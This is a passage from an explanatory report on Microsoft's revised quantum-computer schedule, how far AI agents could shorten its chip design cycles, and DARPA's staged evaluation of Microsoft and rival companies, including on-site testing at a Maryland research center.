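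Microsoft's largest reported speedup applies only to tuning and measuring a device. The team also has to grow the crystal layers, fabricate the chip and cool it. Suppose a hypothetical design cycle takes 16 weeks, with ten for making the chip and six for tuning and measuring it. If agents made tuning and measuring 100 times faster, the cycle would take just over ten weeks, or 63% of the original time. At that rate, seven years of work would take 4.4 years, a large saving, but the machine would still not arrive until late 2030.

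Agents could also reduce the number of cycles, for instance by using simulations to pick a better recipe before anyone makes a chip. If the team needed a third fewer cycles as well, the total would fall to 42%, and seven years would become just under three. So AI could halve a schedule like this one, but only if it improves the team's choices as well as the speed of its measurements. Microsoft has described such uses only in general terms.

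Some measurements can't be shortened, even by AI agents. The recordings behind the 22-second lifetime took about two hours, and no agent could have made them faster on the same wire. Qubits with longer lifetimes take longer to measure this way. The team can save time only by measuring many wires at once.

Automation matters much more for the final machine. A program that tuned a million qubits one after another, at five hours each, would take about 570 years. Tuning has to be automatic, much faster and largely parallel whether the date is 2029 or 2033, so the old plan must already have included automated tuning. AI can therefore explain the change of date only to the extent that it works better or arrived sooner than Microsoft expected. Microsoft had launched Discovery three months before August 2025, so it may have already factored some of the agents' help into the old date.

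It is also hard to credit AI with time that the new material saved. Zander told the BBC that human scientists had come up with the idea of changing materials. A news story on Euronext's website, also based on Zander's comments, reports that Microsoft switched to lead with the help of AI tools for materials science. If both accounts are right, AI can be credited only with the time that the tools saved after the choice of lead.

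### What DARPA evaluates

Microsoft says it has given DARPA all its data and workings, including commercially sensitive material. The agency's evaluators can therefore judge the new date with far more information than outside physicists have.

Microsoft's relationship with DARPA began with the Underexplored Systems for Utility-Scale Quantum Computing (US2QC) program. DARPA chose Microsoft, PsiQuantum and Atom Computing for it in early 2023. In the first phase, according to Microsoft (2024), the company explained its technology in detail. In the second, it designed a prototype, and DARPA examined the design and the engineering plan. Microsoft and PsiQuantum went on to the final phase in February 2025.

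DARPA had meanwhile expanded the program into the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which has three stages:

| Stage | The company's task | Maximum award |
|---|---|---|
| A, six months | Describe a useful quantum computer and a plausible way to build it soon | $1 million |
| B, one year | Write a research plan that identifies the risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | $15 million |
| C | Work with government evaluators to verify that the machine can be built and will operate as intended | $300 million |

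DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) states that the final phase of US2QC has the same technical goals as Stage C, which is why most reports place Microsoft in Stage C.

About 50 experts have taken part in the evaluation since 2023, drawn from DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and national laboratories including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. According to Mobility Engineering's *Microsoft, PsiQuantum Designing Quantum Computer Prototypes for DARPA US2QC Program*, they examined the companies' components, technical approaches, long-term plans and applications, among other things. Much of the earlier work concerned plans. In the final phase, Joe Altepeter of DARPA told MeriTalk, the government would evaluate the complete design, test components and hardware, and assess the performance of major prototypes.

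Microsoft's place in the final phase is evidence in its favor. Experts who had seen confidential data let the company continue twice, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had found an obvious reason why the machine couldn't work. According to Nayak, DARPA concluded at an earlier stage that Microsoft could plausibly build a useful machine in a reasonable time. The physics could still turn out to be wrong. DARPA also made its last selection before Microsoft announced the lead chip and before *Nature* published Legg's critique, so the selection can't be treated as a judgment on either.

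DARPA says its initiative assesses each company on its own merits and is not a competition. Mobility Engineering nevertheless wrote that the evaluators had found Microsoft and PsiQuantum to have the best chance of building a utility-scale machine. According to PostQuantum, the pilot program looked for approaches that nobody else was evaluating rigorously, rather than the best qubits. Microsoft reached the final phase ahead of companies such as IBM partly because it had entered through the pilot.

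DARPA does think that a useful machine is coming. It estimates that at least one company will more likely than not build one by 2033, and Micah Stoutimore, the initiative's managing director, said in October 2026 that the agency increasingly expects this. The estimate covers the whole field, so it implies little about any one company. If $n$ companies each have an independent chance $q$ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

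$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With the six companies now in the final stage, the chance that at least one succeeds exceeds one half when each company's chance $q$ is about 11%. With all 15 active participants, $q$ only needs to be about 4.5%. The real chances are neither equal nor fully independent, but DARPA's argument is similar, because it bases its estimate on different companies facing different obstacles. DARPA also says that every participant might fail.

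DARPA's program uses a target date of 2033, four years after Microsoft's. A favorable assessment could therefore mean that the company is likely to have a useful machine by 2033 but not by 2029. The public may not learn the details either way, since DARPA promises to communicate its results to other parts of the US government.

### The Maryland center and the evaluation so far

According to Antipov, the evaluators assessed Microsoft's work remotely until September 2026, using the company's equipment in Washington state and Europe. On 22 September, Microsoft announced the opening of a 15,000-square-foot research center near the University of Maryland, in a building the state bought and renovated. The center has a workshop where people can gain experience with quantum hardware, and Microsoft is paying for postdoctoral positions at the university.

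Microsoft is providing DARPA with qubits built on Majorana 2 to test independently at the center. *DARPA is about to get close to Microsoft's biggest quantum gamble yet* (Udinmwen, 2026) described this as on-site access. Antipov reports that DARPA's specialists can run their own experiments.

This is better than reviewing recordings that Microsoft chose, because evaluators can ask for a different gate voltage, repeat a measurement on another day or try a region where Microsoft expects the signal to disappear. They could also alternate X and Z readings, which would test the first stage of the roadmap directly. But the center and the devices are Microsoft's, and if the company supplies only its best tetrons, the tests could confirm that those work without showing how many others do. DARPA could avoid this by choosing devices at random from a production batch or asking for results from every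 device in it.

A Live Science report of 27 November brought the evaluation back into the news. According to Antipov's account of the report, Microsoft gives DARPA new results every six months. Савенко (2026), in *Microsoft заявила о квантовом прорыве, теперь американские военные проверят*, wrote two days later that no final results of the evaluation were available. DARPA does not appear to have published any by early December. The center had opened only a little over two months earlier, so the lack of published results is not evidence for or against the qubits.

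### Other companies' dates

IBM is also aiming for 2029, according to Reuters' *Microsoft unveils AI-redesigned Majorana 2 quantum chip, targets commercial systems by 2029*, and Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, said that all the industry's roadmaps somehow lead to about 2030. The companies' starting points differ much more than their dates. Atom Computing reports that it has built systems with more than 1,200 qubits, about a hundred times as many as Majorana 2. Microsoft argues that better qubits will let it catch up, which makes the missing X data more important than the qubit count. On 7 October, DARPA moved Atom Computing, IBM, IonQ and Diraq into Stage C. As part of the program, Microsoft will supply one of these rivals, Atom Computing, with error-correcting codes and support for algorithms.
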